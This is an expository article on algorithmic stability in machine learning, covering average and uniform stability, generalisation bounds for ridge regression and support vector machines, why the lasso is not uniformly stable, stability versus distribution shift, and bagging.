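# Can learning systems prefer solutions that stay stable when the training sample changes?

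## What it means for a learned solution to be stable

Algorithmic stability is the degree to which a learning algorithm's output stays the same when its training data changes. A learning algorithm takes a finite set of examples, such as 200 patient records with diagnoses, and returns a solution, in this case a rule for predicting the next patient's diagnosis. If different patients had come to the hospital, the records would have been different, and the rule probably would have been too. A stable algorithm would produce similar rules from both sets of records.

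Devroye and Wagner introduced the notion in 1979, and in 2002 Bousquet and Elisseeff proved that a strict version of it keeps the error on new data close to the error on the training data. Statisticians also value stability for its own sake, since a finding that vanishes when a few records are removed is hard to trust. Barber and Samworth (2026), in *Algorithmic stability via ensembling*, list generalisation, reproducibility and robustness among the properties that earlier work has linked to stability. Robustness can mean that the learned rule changes little when a few records are removed, or that it still works at another hospital, and a learner may achieve one without the other.

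### From a sample to a solution

The training sample is $S = (z_1, \dots, z_n)$, where each example $z = (x, y)$ pairs an input with its label. We assume that the examples are drawn independently from one probability distribution. A learning algorithm $A$ maps a sample $S$ to a solution $A(S)$. A loss $\ell(f, z)$ measures how badly a solution $f$ does on an example $z$. The simplest loss for classification is the zero-one loss, which is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one.

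The training error $R_S(f)$ is the average loss over the $n$ examples in $S$. The risk $R(f)$ is the expected loss on a fresh example from the same source. Practitioners cannot observe the risk directly, so they set some examples aside before training and measure the fraction the solution gets right. This held-out accuracy estimates $1 - R(f)$ under the zero-one loss. The generalisation gap is the difference $R(f) - R_S(f)$.

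A learner "prefers" some solutions if it chooses them over others that fit the sample about equally well, and there are always others. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives an example using functions from the numbers 0 to 18 into the same numbers. A learner has seen that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. About 288 quintillion functions agree with these observations, including the identity function, which sends 0 to 0, and a certain cubic polynomial (in arithmetic modulo 19), which sends 0 to 9. Both fit the observations equally well, so something outside the data has to make the learner choose the identity. A preference for stability could be what does this. The usual way to build in a preference is regularisation, which means anything that makes a learner favour some well-fitting solutions over others. Its most familiar form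 is a penalty on large weights.

Stability is a property of the map $A$, not of any single solution. Inspecting one predictor does not show what the algorithm would have returned for other data. A "stable solution" is therefore shorthand for a case where the algorithm would have returned much the same solution if the training sample had changed. To prefer such solutions, a learner needs a criterion it can apply with only one sample.

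### What changes

Stability is always stability under some particular change. Barber and Samworth build this into their definition. They consider an algorithm whose output is a number between 0 and 1, such as a predicted probability, and a distribution $P$ over pairs $(Z, Z')$, where $Z$ is the original data and $Z'$ an altered version. The algorithm is stable with respect to $P$ if

$$\mathbb{E}_{(Z,Z')\sim P}\left[(A(Z) - A(Z'))^2\right]$$

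is small. Another choice of $P$ gives another property, and an algorithm may have one and lack the other.

The smallest change to the training sample is to remove or replace one example. Replacing an example amounts to removing one and adding another, so a limit on the effect of a removal gives a limit twice as large on the effect of a replacement, as *Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability* (2023) notes.

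A much larger change is to redraw the whole sample, taking $n$ new examples from the same source, as when a second laboratory repeats a study. This amounts to $n$ successive replacements, and effects that are negligible individually can add up. Redrawing is hard to test because an analyst who had a second sample would normally have added it to the first. Deleting records from the existing sample is easier, but Barber and Samworth report the known result that no empirical test can certify even this kind of stability when data are limited, so a guarantee has to come from a proof about the algorithm.

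The seed may also change while the sample stays the same. The seed is the number that fixes the random choices in training, such as a neural network's starting weights and the order in which it processes the examples. Theorems about randomised algorithms often don't cover this change. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, explains that the usual analysis compares two runs on neighbouring samples with the same seed and then averages over seeds. An algorithm that ignores its data and picks a predictor at random is perfectly stable by that standard, even though it returns a different predictor with every seed.

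Changing the data source differs from changing the training sample because the learner need not run again. In *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026) distinguish a learning algorithm's sensitivity to its training examples from a fixed predictor's behaviour when the population changes. In their illustration, a model predicts a positive outcome for 80% of the people in one group and 40% of those in another. As the second group's share of the population rises from 0% to 100%, the overall rate of positive predictions falls from 80% to 40%, although the model stays the same. A distribution shift is a difference between the source of the training data and the source of the data the model is used on. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) lists changes in how common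 each label is and changes in how the inputs relate to the labels as forms of distribution shift.

### What stays the same

Whether a solution counts as stable also depends on what one compares before and after the sample changes. The strictest comparison is between the weights, because identical weights give identical predictions, but different weights can too. For example, if a table contains the same measurement in two columns, a linear model can put its whole weight on either column, or split it between them, and make exactly the same predictions. Zhao makes the general point that two solutions can be far apart in weight space and give almost identical predictions. This is a problem for someone who reads the weights as an account of which measurements matter, but not for someone who only wants forecasts.

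A stable average loss is a weaker requirement than stable predictions. Two solutions can make the same number of mistakes on different cases, so the average loss can stay the same while the predictions change. Kearns and Ron proposed stability of the average loss in 1999 and called it error stability. *An Exponential Efron-Stein Inequality for Lq Stable Learning Rules* (2019) recounts that error stability is too weak to guarantee even a small generalisation gap.

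*Almost-everywhere algorithmic stability and generalization error* (Kutin and Niyogi, 2002) describes a learner whose average loss on new data is stable but whose training error is a poor guide to that loss. The learner stores its training examples, which are points between 0 and 1 labelled plus or minus one. If a new point lies within a tiny distance of a stored point, the learner returns the nearest stored point's label. Otherwise it returns plus one. Replacing one example changes the predictions only in a small part of the interval, so the average loss on new data hardly changes. But nearly every new point is too far from the stored points to get a stored label, so the learner returns plus one. If 40% of the labels are minus one, its error on new data approaches 40%, while its training error is zero.

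### Average and uniform stability

The failure of error stability suggests measuring the change in loss at the very example that goes in or out. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, define average stability in this way. Take the training sample $S$ and a second, independent sample $S' = (z'_1, \dots, z'_n)$ from the same source. Let $S^{(i)}$ be the sample $S$ with its $i$-th example replaced by $z'_i$. The average stability of $A$ is

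$$\Delta(A) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\ell(A(S), z'_i) - \ell(A(S^{(i)}), z'_i)\Big)\right].$$

Each term compares the loss at $z'_i$ of a solution trained without that example and of a solution trained with it. (The second sample is only a device for the analysis and nobody has to collect it.)

This quantity equals the expected generalisation gap, exactly, and the proof takes only a few lines. The example $z'_i$ played no part in training $A(S)$, so the expected value of $\ell(A(S), z'_i)$ is the expected risk $\mathbb{E}[R(A(S))]$. The example $z'_i$ did play a part in training $A(S^{(i)})$. Since $z_i$ and $z'_i$ come from the same source independently of everything else, the pair $(S^{(i)}, z'_i)$ has the same distribution as the pair $(S, z_i)$, and therefore

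$$\mathbb{E}\left[\ell(A(S^{(i)}), z'_i)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(A(S), z_i)\right].$$

The average of the right-hand side over $i$ is the expected training error. Subtracting gives

$$\Delta(A) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(A(S)) - R_S(A(S))\right].$$

The argument requires no assumptions about the learner or the size of its class of solutions, but its first step fails unless the fresh example comes from the training source. The identity also does not determine how large the error is. A learner that returns the same useless rule for every sample has an average stability of zero and an expected gap of zero. Zhao adds that average stability is signed, so positive and negative changes can cancel, and that it concerns an expectation rather than the particular sample someone has.

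Uniform stability replaces the averages with a worst case:

$$\Delta_{\sup}(A) = \sup_{S,\,\tilde S,\,z}\big|\ell(A(S), z) - \ell(A(\tilde S), z)\big|,$$

where $S$ and $\tilde S$ range over all pairs of samples that differ in one example, and $z$ over all possible test points. Uniform stability can never be smaller than the size of average stability, so it limits the expected gap, and for penalised regression it yields explicit bounds.

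Uniform stability is too strict to be useful for classifiers that output a bare label. Kutin and Niyogi show that if such an algorithm has a uniform stability below 1 in the zero-one loss, it must return the same classifier whatever the data. The loss is always 0 or 1, so if replacing one example changes it by less than 1, it doesn't change at all, and replacing one example at a time can turn any sample into any other. Kutin and Niyogi therefore work with weaker conditions that allow exceptions on a small fraction of samples. A learner that picks the classifier with the lowest training error from a finite set fails the uniform condition. But if one classifier has a lower true error than all the others, replacing an example changes the learner's choice only on a fraction of samples that shrinks exponentially with $n$.

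### A learner with two features

A small example of that kind shows the difference between redrawing the training sample and distribution shift. Suppose a learner must predict a yes-or-no label using one of two yes-or-no features. It counts how often each feature matches the label in 200 training examples and keeps the one with more matches, tossing a coin if they tie. The core feature is right 80% of the time in every source. The other is a shortcut feature, meaning that it predicts the label in the training source but not elsewhere. It is right 95% of the time in training and 10% of the time after a shift. Given the label, the two features err independently.

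The choice depends on the shortcut's lead, which is its number of matches minus the core feature's. On each example, the lead rises by one if only the shortcut is right, which has probability 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19, and falls by one if only the core feature is right, which has probability 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04. Otherwise it stays the same. So each example adds 0.15 to the lead on average, with a variance of 0.23 − 0.15² = 0.2075. Over 200 examples, the lead has a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of about 6.4. The core feature can be chosen only if the lead is more than four and a half standard deviations below its mean, which happens in roughly one sample in a million.

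If the shortcut is right only 81% of the time in training, the two probabilities become 0.81 × 0.20 = 0.162 and 0.19 × 0.80 = 0.152. The shortcut's lead after 200 examples then has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of about 7.9, so whether it is ahead depends largely on chance. By the normal approximation, it is ahead in 57.5% of samples, behind in 37.6% and level in 4.9%. With ties settled by the coin toss, it wins in about 60%.

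| | Shortcut right 95% in training | Shortcut right 81% in training |
|---|---|---|
| Samples in which the shortcut wins | practically all | about 60% |
| Chance that two fresh samples give different features | practically none | about 48% |
| Held-out accuracy | 95% | 81% or 80% |
| Accuracy after the shift | 10% | 10% or 80% |

With the 95% shortcut the learner is about as stable as a learner can be, and it fails badly after the shift. With the 81% shortcut it is unstable, and what happens after the shift depends on the luck of the draw. Held-out accuracy gives almost no warning, because it differs by a single percentage point between a solution that survives and one that does worse than guessing. (Researchers at Google later found a similar pattern in large networks and called it underspecification.)

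The measured stability of the 81% shortcut also depends heavily on how the sample is changed and what is compared. Replacing one example changes which feature the learner chooses in only about 2.6% of samples, compared with 48% for a full redraw. The two features have nearly the same average loss on the training source, but their predictions disagree on 31.4% of cases. The generalisation gap remains small, at 1.5 points. When two features score almost equally well, the chosen one has usually benefited from some luck in the training sample, so it scores about 82.1% there and 80.6% on held-out data. By the identity, this gap equals the learner's average stability.

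More data would make the choice more stable, but the learner would settle on the wrong feature. With about 17,000 examples, it picks the 81% shortcut in 99% of samples. Another way to stabilize the choice is to have the learner keep a default feature unless the other leads by more than 20 matches. With 200 examples, it then returns the default in about 99% of samples or more, whichever feature that is, and this lowers held-out accuracy by at most about one point. Accuracy after the shift is almost always 80% if the default is the core feature and 10% if it is the shortcut. The rule is about equally stable in both cases, and the learner can't tell from the 200 examples which default is the good one.

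Stability under redrawing and robustness to a shift are different properties. The stable choice failed because of the assumption that the shortcut is right 10% of the time in the other source, not because it was stable. Had the shortcut stayed at 95% there, the stable choice would also have been the best one. An unstable choice can also be robust. If the 81% shortcut were replaced with a second core feature that is right 81% of the time everywhere, the choice would still flip from sample to sample, but accuracy after the shift would be 80% or 81%. *Causally-Guided Diffusion for Stable Feature Selection* (2026) raises the same concern about feature selection, objecting that methods which look for consistency across resampled data do not explicitly model differences between data sources.

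A claim that a method produces stable solutions thus leaves three questions open. Which change does the solution withstand? How much accuracy does the method lose, and how much extra data or computation does it need? Does the solution still work after a distribution shift?

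## Penalising large weights in ridge regression and the lasso

A linear model predicts a number by multiplying each input feature by a weight and adding up the results. Least squares, the standard way to fit such a model, chooses the weights that minimise the average squared error on the training sample. When two features carry almost the same information, these weights can change greatly from one sample to the next.

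Suppose an engineer predicts how much power a building's cooling system draws from two thermometers that hang side by side. In suitable units, each reading has mean zero and variance one, and the power equals the sum of the two readings plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, so the correct weights are 1 and 1. The readings have a correlation of 0.999, and the engineer has 100 examples. If the temperatures stay fixed and only the noise changes from sample to sample, each least-squares weight has a standard deviation of 2.24. One sample might give weights of 3.2 and −1.2, and another −1.1 and 3.0.

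The sum of the two weights is much steadier, with a standard deviation of 0.10. Raising both weights together changes the predictions a lot, so the sample tightly constrains the sum. Raising one and lowering the other changes the predictions only when the thermometers disagree, which they rarely do. The variance of the solution along either direction is $1/(n\mu)$, where $\mu$, the variance of the inputs along that direction, is 1.999 for the sum and 0.001 for the difference.

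Ridge regression, a form of Tikhonov regularisation, adds a penalty on the squared weights. It minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - w\cdot x_i)^2 + \lambda\|w\|^2,$$

where $\|w\|^2$ is the sum of the squared weights and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Weights of 3.2 and −1.2 incur a penalty of about 11.7λ and weights of 1 and 1 a penalty of only 2λ, although the two pairs make nearly the same predictions. Along each direction, ridge multiplies the least-squares solution by $\mu/(\mu+\lambda)$. With λ = 0.1 this factor is 0.95 for the sum and 0.01 for the difference. Nearly all the noise in the difference disappears, at the price of a bias, since the weights now average 0.95 instead of 1.

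| | Least squares | Ridge, λ = 0.01 | Ridge, λ = 0.1 | Ridge, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of each weight | 1.00 | 0.995 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| Standard deviation of each weight | 2.24 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Excess squared error | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.018 | 0.449 |

The excess squared error is the expected squared error on new labels from the same source, minus the part due to noise that no model can predict. A light penalty halves this excess error. The strongest penalty gives the most stable weights but by far the worst predictions.

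### How far one example can move the solution

Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, proved that a squared penalty makes a learner uniformly stable. Their theorem covers any learner that minimises an average loss plus $\lambda\|w\|^2$, provided that the loss is convex in the prediction and has a slope of at most $G$, so that moving a prediction by one unit changes the loss by at most $G$. (A loss with this second property is called Lipschitz.) The inputs must have length at most $B$. Removing one example then changes the loss at any test point by at most $G^2B^2/(2\lambda n)$. Replacing an example costs at most twice as much, so in the replacement convention the uniform stability is at most

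$$\gamma = \frac{G^2B^2}{\lambda n}.$$

The factor of two matters when comparing papers, because some authors define stability by removal and others by replacement.

The proof rests on the curvature that the penalty adds. Let $w$ minimise the full objective $F$, and let $w'$ minimise $F'$, which lacks the term for example $z_i$ but still divides by $n$. Because of the penalty, moving away from either minimum raises the objective by at least λ times the squared distance:

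$$F(w') \ge F(w) + \lambda\|w-w'\|^2, \qquad F'(w) \ge F'(w') + \lambda\|w-w'\|^2.$$

When the two inequalities are added, everything cancels except the missing term, which leaves

$$2\lambda\|w-w'\|^2 \le \frac{1}{n}\big(\ell(w',z_i)-\ell(w,z_i)\big) \le \frac{GB}{n}\|w-w'\|.$$

The two solutions are therefore at most $GB/(2\lambda n)$ apart, and their losses at any test point differ by at most $GB$ times that distance. In the thermometer example, the squared error has a curvature of only 0.001 in the direction of the difference, and a penalty of λ = 0.1 raises that curvature to 0.101.

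The theorem needs a bound on the slope of the loss. The slope of the squared loss grows with the error, so applying the theorem to ridge regression requires a bound on the predictions. Bousquet and Elisseeff's worked example takes the slope to be at most twice the largest label, which is right if predictions stay within the range of the labels. However, their lemma only keeps predictions below a multiple of $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$. For labels between 0 and 1, inputs of length at most 1 and λ = 0.1, the slope could then reach 8.3 instead of 2, which would make the stability bound about 17 times larger. The bound would still fall in proportion to $1/n$ for a fixed λ.

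A support vector machine is a simpler case. This classifier is trained with the same penalty and the hinge loss $\max(0, 1 - y\,w\cdot x)$, where the label $y$ is 1 or −1. The slope of this loss is at most 1. With inputs of length at most 1 and $n$ = 1,000 examples, γ is 0.001 for λ = 1 and 0.01 for λ = 0.1.

### From stability to a guarantee on new data

Uniform stability limits the expected generalisation gap to γ. A practitioner has only one sample, though, and would like a bound that holds for most samples. Bousquet and Elisseeff proved that if the loss lies between 0 and $M$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

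$$R(A(S)) \le R_S(A(S)) + \gamma + (2n\gamma + M)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For the support vector machine, capping the hinge loss at 1 when measuring performance gives $M = 1$. At 95% confidence, the bound on the gap is then 0.12 for λ = 1 and 0.82 for λ = 0.1.

The penalty that gives the bound of 0.12 on the gap also forces a high training loss. With λ = 1, it keeps the weight vector no longer than 0.5, so no output exceeds 0.5 in size and every training example has a hinge loss of at least 0.5. Adding 0.12 puts the guaranteed upper limit on the loss at 0.62 or more, which is worse than the error rate of a coin toss. Measuring the loss with a narrower margin, fixed in advance at 0.25, can lower the guaranteed error rate to 0.35 if the classifier clears that margin on all the training examples. With 100,000 examples and λ = 0.1, the bound on the gap is 0.08.

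How much accuracy must a learner give up for its stability? Let $w^*$ be any fixed weight vector that predicts well. The learner's solution does at least as well as $w^*$ on the penalised objective, and its expected gap is at most γ, so

$$\mathbb{E}[R(A(S))] \le R(w^*) + \lambda\|w^*\|^2 + \frac{G^2B^2}{\lambda n}.$$

A larger λ raises the second term and lowers the third. Their sum is smallest when $\lambda = GB/(\|w^*\|\sqrt{n})$, where it equals $2GB\|w^*\|/\sqrt{n}$. If $G$, $B$ and $\|w^*\|$ are all 1 and there are 1,000 examples, this λ is about 0.03 and the expected loss exceeds that of $w^*$ by at most about 0.063.

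The best λ thus shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$, which makes γ shrink at the same rate. The high-probability bound of 2002 is then too loose to be useful. For a loss that cannot exceed 1, it gives a gap of 2.5 at 1,000 examples and 2.45 at a million. This is because the proof treats the gap as a single quantity that each example can shift by roughly γ, and $n$ shifts can add up to about $\sqrt{n}$ times γ.

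Later proofs use the fact that the gap is nearly a sum of $n$ terms, each of which averages to zero over its own example when the other examples stay fixed. *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Feldman and Vondrák, 2018) made the first improvement, and *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate* (Feldman and Vondrák, 2019) came close to the best possible rate. Later that year, *Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy, 2019) gave a shorter proof and removed one of the logarithmic terms. *Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, 2026), an August preprint, removed the remaining factor of $\log n$. The table omits numerical constants.

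| Year of the bound | Part that depends on stability | Gap when γ is about $1/\sqrt{n}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | $\gamma\sqrt{n\log(1/\delta)}$ | does not shrink |
| 2018 | $\sqrt{\gamma M\log(1/\delta)}$ | $n^{-1/4}$ |
| 2019, Feldman and Vondrák | $\gamma\log n\,\log(n/\delta)$ | $(\log n)^2/\sqrt{n}$ |
| 2019, Bousquet and colleagues | $\gamma\log n\,\log(1/\delta)$ | $\log n/\sqrt{n}$ |
| 2026 | $\gamma\log(1/\delta)$ | $1/\sqrt{n}$ |

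Every bound also contains a sampling term, $M\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/n}$, which would remain even if the learner ignored its data.

The constants in these bounds matter at ordinary sample sizes. For the support vector machine with 1,000 examples and λ = 1, the 2026 bound with its published constants gives a gap of about 0.47 at 95% confidence, compared with 0.12 from the 2002 bound. The 2026 bound is tighter for large samples with a weak penalty: with a million examples and λ = 0.001, it gives 0.28, compared with 2.45 from the 2002 bound.

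Bounds that rely on stability alone leave little room for improvement. Liu and Lu (2020), in *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, showed that a gap of order $\gamma + M/\sqrt{n}$ is unavoidable in general. Dewasurendra (2026), in *The Sharp Tail of Uniform Stability*, another August preprint, constructs a uniformly stable learner whose gap matches the newest upper bound, up to constants, at every confidence level in the usual range. The construction is artificial, and its number of features grows exponentially with the sample size. A particular method such as ridge regression may well have a smaller gap, but a proof would have to use some property of the method besides $\gamma$ and $M$.

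### Why the lasso is not uniformly stable

The lasso replaces the squared weights in the penalty with their absolute values, and so minimises the average squared error plus $\lambda\sum_j|w_j|$. Analysts use it because it sets many weights to exactly zero and so selects features. For a single feature with variance one and covariance $c$ with the label, ridge gives the weight $c/(1+\lambda)$, which is zero only if $c$ is zero. The lasso instead moves $c$ towards zero by $\lambda/2$, and sets the weight to zero if $|c|$ is at most $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.2$ and $c = 0.05$, the ridge weight is 0.042 and the lasso weight is 0.

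Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2012), in *Sparse Algorithms Are Not Stable*, argue that this kind of selection conflicts with uniform stability. They prove this for the lasso in *Robust Regression and Lasso* (2008) by duplicating every column of a data table. Let $w$ be a lasso solution for the original table. In the doubled table, it is optimal to put the weights $w$ on either set of columns and zeros on the other. Suppose the training data gains one example with the label 0, zeros in the first set of columns and an input $x$ in the second. The solution with $w$ on the first set predicts this example perfectly and remains optimal. Without this example, the learner may return the solution with $w$ on the second set, which predicts $w\cdot x$ for it. By choosing the worst table and the worst $x$, Xu and colleagues make this error as large as any the lasso can make on a zero-labelled example with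 the original columns, and this worst case does not shrink as the sample grows.

The argument works only if the lasso breaks a tie in the unfavourable way, because both arrangements are optimal once the example is gone. A small change to the thermometer example removes the tie. Suppose that in 999 of the 1,000 examples the two thermometers agree, reading either 1 or −1, and the label is twice the reading. In the remaining example, the second thermometer has failed and reads 0, while the first reads 1 and the label is 2. With λ = 0.2, the lasso has a unique solution, which gives weight 1.9 to the first thermometer and 0 to the second. If the first thermometer had failed instead, the weights would be 0 and 1.9. Whether there are 1,000 examples or a million, replacing that one example changes the prediction for an input of 1 and 0, where the label is 2, from 1.9 to 0, and the squared error from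 0.01 to 4.

Ridge regression with the same λ and 1,000 examples gives weights of 0.912 and 0.907. Replacing the example swaps them, so the prediction for the input of 1 and 0 changes by only about 0.005. The prediction is poor, with a squared error of about 1.2, because ridge regression gives nearly equal weight to both thermometers and one of them is broken.

The lasso's predictions can still be stable for most inputs. When both thermometers work, its two solutions both predict 1.9 times the common reading. If one new input in 1,000 comes from a failed thermometer, swapping the solutions changes the squared error by at most 0.004 on average. The lasso is not uniformly stable because uniform stability covers every possible test point, however rare. But a learner can predict well without being uniformly stable. In the same 2008 paper, Xu and colleagues rewrite the lasso as a robust optimisation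 problem and prove that it is consistent under suitable conditions, meaning that its expected error approaches that of the best linear model as the sample grows, if λ shrinks slowly enough.

Uniform stability conflicts with dropping duplicate features, not with setting weights to zero. Zou and Hastie's elastic net (2005) adds the two penalties together, and the absolute-value part still sets the weights of weak features to zero. The squared part supplies the curvature that the stability proof needs, so the same bound on γ holds for a loss of bounded slope. *Sufficient Conditions for Uniform Stability of Regularization Algorithms* (Poggio, Rosasco and Wibisono, 2009) shows more generally that a suitable convexity property of the penalty is enough. The elastic net does not discard one of two identical columns, because splitting the weight equally between them makes the squared penalty smaller.

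An analyst who wants to interpret the selected features can list the duplicates instead of dropping them. *Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors* (2025) considers four features in two pairs, where either member of a pair can replace the other. One feature from each pair makes a good model, so there are four good models. The paper proposes reporting all four and labelling the interchangeable features as substitutes. This seems a better summary than a single list, which would depend on chance variation in the sample. It also avoids a weakness of stability selection, which reruns a method on many subsamples and keeps the features it picks often. If the method picks one substitute in some subsamples and the other in the rest, it may pick neither often enough to be kept.

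### Stability and whether a problem can be learned at all

The lasso can learn without uniform stability, so some weaker form of stability must be closer to what learning requires. Mukherjee, Niyogi and colleagues (2002), in *Statistical Learning*, found one for empirical risk minimisation, the rule that returns the solution with the lowest training error in a given class. Their condition compares the loss on an example when the training sample includes it and when it is left out, and allows exceptions on a small fraction of samples. They prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient for the rule to be consistent, which here means that its risk approaches the lowest in the class as the sample grows. With additional leave-one-out conditions, it also ensures that other learners generalise.

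An older theory had already characterised the learnable problems in classification and regression through uniform convergence, which means that training error approaches risk for all the solutions in the class at once. In *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues (2010) studied a more general setting, where a problem can be learnable even when uniform convergence fails and minimising the training error does not work. They show that a problem is learnable exactly when there is a stable rule that also comes close to the minimum training error as the data grow. The training error condition excludes a rule that returns the same useless answer for every sample.

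A penalty on the squared weights can make an unstable learner stable. Let each example be a list of 10 million fair coin tosses, and let a solution be a vector of length at most 1 with one weight per toss. The loss is the length of the vector after setting the weight of every toss that came up tails to zero. The zero vector always has a loss of 0. After 20 examples, about ten positions will have come up tails every time, and a vector with a weight of 1 on one of them also has a training loss of 0, but its expected loss on a new example is 0.5. A learner that minimises only the training loss may return this vector, but adding any positive penalty on the squared weights forces it to return the zero vector.

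### After a shift

All of these generalisation theorems assume that new examples come from the same source as the training examples. Uniform stability does not need this assumption, because γ limits the change in loss at every test point, whatever its source. A stable solution is therefore just as reproducible in a second building as in the first. If it performs badly there, a solution trained with one example replaced would perform about as badly.

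Whether it fails depends on how the correct weights are split between the two thermometers, which is hard to tell from the training sample. In the earlier case, with 100 examples and a correlation of 0.999, suppose that the thermometers in a second building hang in different rooms, so their readings are uncorrelated. The correct weights might be 1 and 1, as before, or they might be 2 and 0, in which case the second thermometer is a shortcut feature that was useful only because it tracked the first. The table gives the excess squared error of least squares and of ridge with λ = 0.1.

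| Correct weights | Method | Training source | Second building |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | Least squares | 0.020 | 10.0 |
| 1 and 1 | Ridge | 0.018 | 0.010 |
| 2 and 0 | Least squares | 0.020 | 10.0 |
| 2 and 0 | Ridge | 0.020 | 1.97 |

Ridge does better than least squares in both cases, because the large weights of opposite sign that least squares assigns cause very large errors once the thermometers disagree. But ridge's weights are close to 0.95 each whichever pair is correct. Those weights are nearly ideal for the first pair and badly wrong for the second, and the errors on the training source differ by only 0.002.

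The lasso is riskier. If the correct weights are 2 and 0 and λ is 0.2, it keeps only the first thermometer in about 51% of samples, only the second in about 19%, and both in the rest. Its excess error in the second building is about 0.02 if it keeps only the first and about 7.6 if it keeps only the second.

More data from the first building would eventually be enough for least squares to separate the two cases, and its excess error in the second building falls to 0.10 with 10,000 examples. When the correct weights are 2 and 0, the excess error of ridge with λ fixed at 0.1 would stay at 1.97. The ridge solution would be more stable than before, but half its weight would still be on the wrong thermometer.

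## Averaging over resampled training sets

Ridge regression gets its stability from a penalty in the objective, so the method works only for learners that minimise an objective of that kind. Bagging, short for bootstrap aggregating, leaves the learner as it is and changes only the data that go in and the treatment of the outputs. Breiman (1996), in *Bagging Predictors*, described the procedure:

1. Draw many new training sets at random from the original sample.
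2. Train the learner separately on each one.
3. Average the resulting predictions, or take a majority vote if they are class labels.

Breiman's version draws each new set from the original with replacement and makes it the same size, so some examples appear several times and about 37% do not appear at all. A common variant, subbagging, draws a smaller set without replacement. Both versions average the trained models' outputs rather than their weights, as ensembles of language models do.

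### Why averaging helps an unstable learner

Take an input $x$ with the true value $y$, and let $\varphi(x,S)$ be the prediction of a learner trained on the sample $S$. Over fresh samples from the same source,

$$\mathbb{E}_S\left[(y-\varphi(x,S))^2\right] = (y-\bar\varphi(x))^2 + \mathrm{Var}_S(\varphi(x,S)),$$

where $\bar\varphi(x)$ is the average prediction. A single solution has, on average, the error on the left. The averaged prediction has only the first term on the right. If four samples lead to predictions of 7, 9, 12 and 14 and the true value is 10, the mean squared error is 7.5, and 7.25 of this is variance. The average of the four predictions is 10.5, with a squared error of 0.25.

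The gain from averaging therefore equals the variance of the predictions, so it is largest for unstable learners. But an analyst with only one sample has to approximate fresh samples by resampling it, and for a stable learner, averaging over the resamples may be slightly less accurate than training once on all the data. In Breiman's simulated regressions with 30 features and 60 examples, bagging helped models that used a small selected subset of the features, because the selection was unstable, and hurt models that used nearly all of them.

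Voting can also make predictions worse, because it amplifies whatever the learner does most often, including its mistakes. Suppose that for some input the label is 1 with probability 0.9, and that the learner predicts 1 after training on 60% of possible samples. A single solution is then right with probability 0.58, and a majority vote over many samples is right with probability 0.90. If only 40% of samples lead to the prediction 1, these probabilities fall to 0.42 and 0.10.

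Breiman mainly tested bagging on decision trees, which sort an input through a sequence of yes-or-no questions about its features. Changing a few training examples can change an early question and, with it, everything further down the tree. Bagging reduced the error rate by 6% to 77% on eleven classification data sets, and the mean squared error by 21% to 46% on five regression data sets.

| Data set | Measure | Single tree | Bagged trees | Reduction |
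|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waveform (simulated) | Error rate | 29.1% | 19.3% | 34% |
| Diabetes | Error rate | 25.3% | 23.9% | 6% |
| Space shuttle controls | Error rate | 0.062% | 0.014% | 77% |
| Boston house prices | Squared error | 20.0 | 11.6 | 42% |
| Ozone | Squared error | 23.9 | 18.8 | 21% |

No classifier can get below 14% error on the waveform data, so bagging removed about two thirds of the avoidable error there. The 43% reduction in error on heart-attack records deserves less weight. To enlarge the group of patients who had died, Breiman copied each of their records nine times, apparently before splitting the data, so many test records would have had copies in the training set.

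Bagging changed nothing for nearest-neighbour classifiers, which give a new input the label of the most similar training example. That example appears in about 63% of the resampled sets, so with two classes its label nearly always wins the vote.

Averaging required only modest computation. On the waveform data, the error fell to 21.8% with 10 resampled sets and 19.4% with 25, and going from 50 to 100 made no difference. Breiman noted that the gain in accuracy meant losing a simple, readable tree.

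### A guarantee for any learner with bounded outputs

These experiments measured accuracy, and for a long time theorems about the stability of bagging assumed that the underlying learner was already stable or that the subsamples were a vanishing fraction of the data. Soloff, Barber and Willett removed both assumptions in *Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability*. Their theorem requires only that the outputs lie in a known range, say from 0 to 1. Let $\hat f(x)$ be the average prediction over all subsamples containing a fraction $p$ of the $n$ examples, and let $\hat f^{\setminus i}(x)$ be the same average after the removal of example $i$, with subsamples of the same size. For any data set, any test input and any $\varepsilon > 0$, the fraction of examples whose removal changes the prediction by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most

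$$\delta = \frac{1}{4(n-1)\,\varepsilon^2}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

With 1,000 examples and subsamples of 500, this is $0.00025/\varepsilon^2$.

| Change in the prediction | Examples whose removal can cause it |
|---|---|
| More than 0.02 | at most 625 of 1,000 |
| More than 0.05 | at most 100 |
| More than 0.10 | at most 25 |
| More than 0.25 | at most 4 |

The reason is easiest to see if each example enters a subsample independently with probability $p$. Let $Y$ be the output of the learner on a random subsample and let $I_i$ be 1 if the subsample contains example $i$ and 0 otherwise. Removing example $i$ amounts to averaging only over the subsamples that lack it, which gives

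$$\hat f(x)-\hat f^{\setminus i}(x) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Y, I_i)}{1-p}.$$

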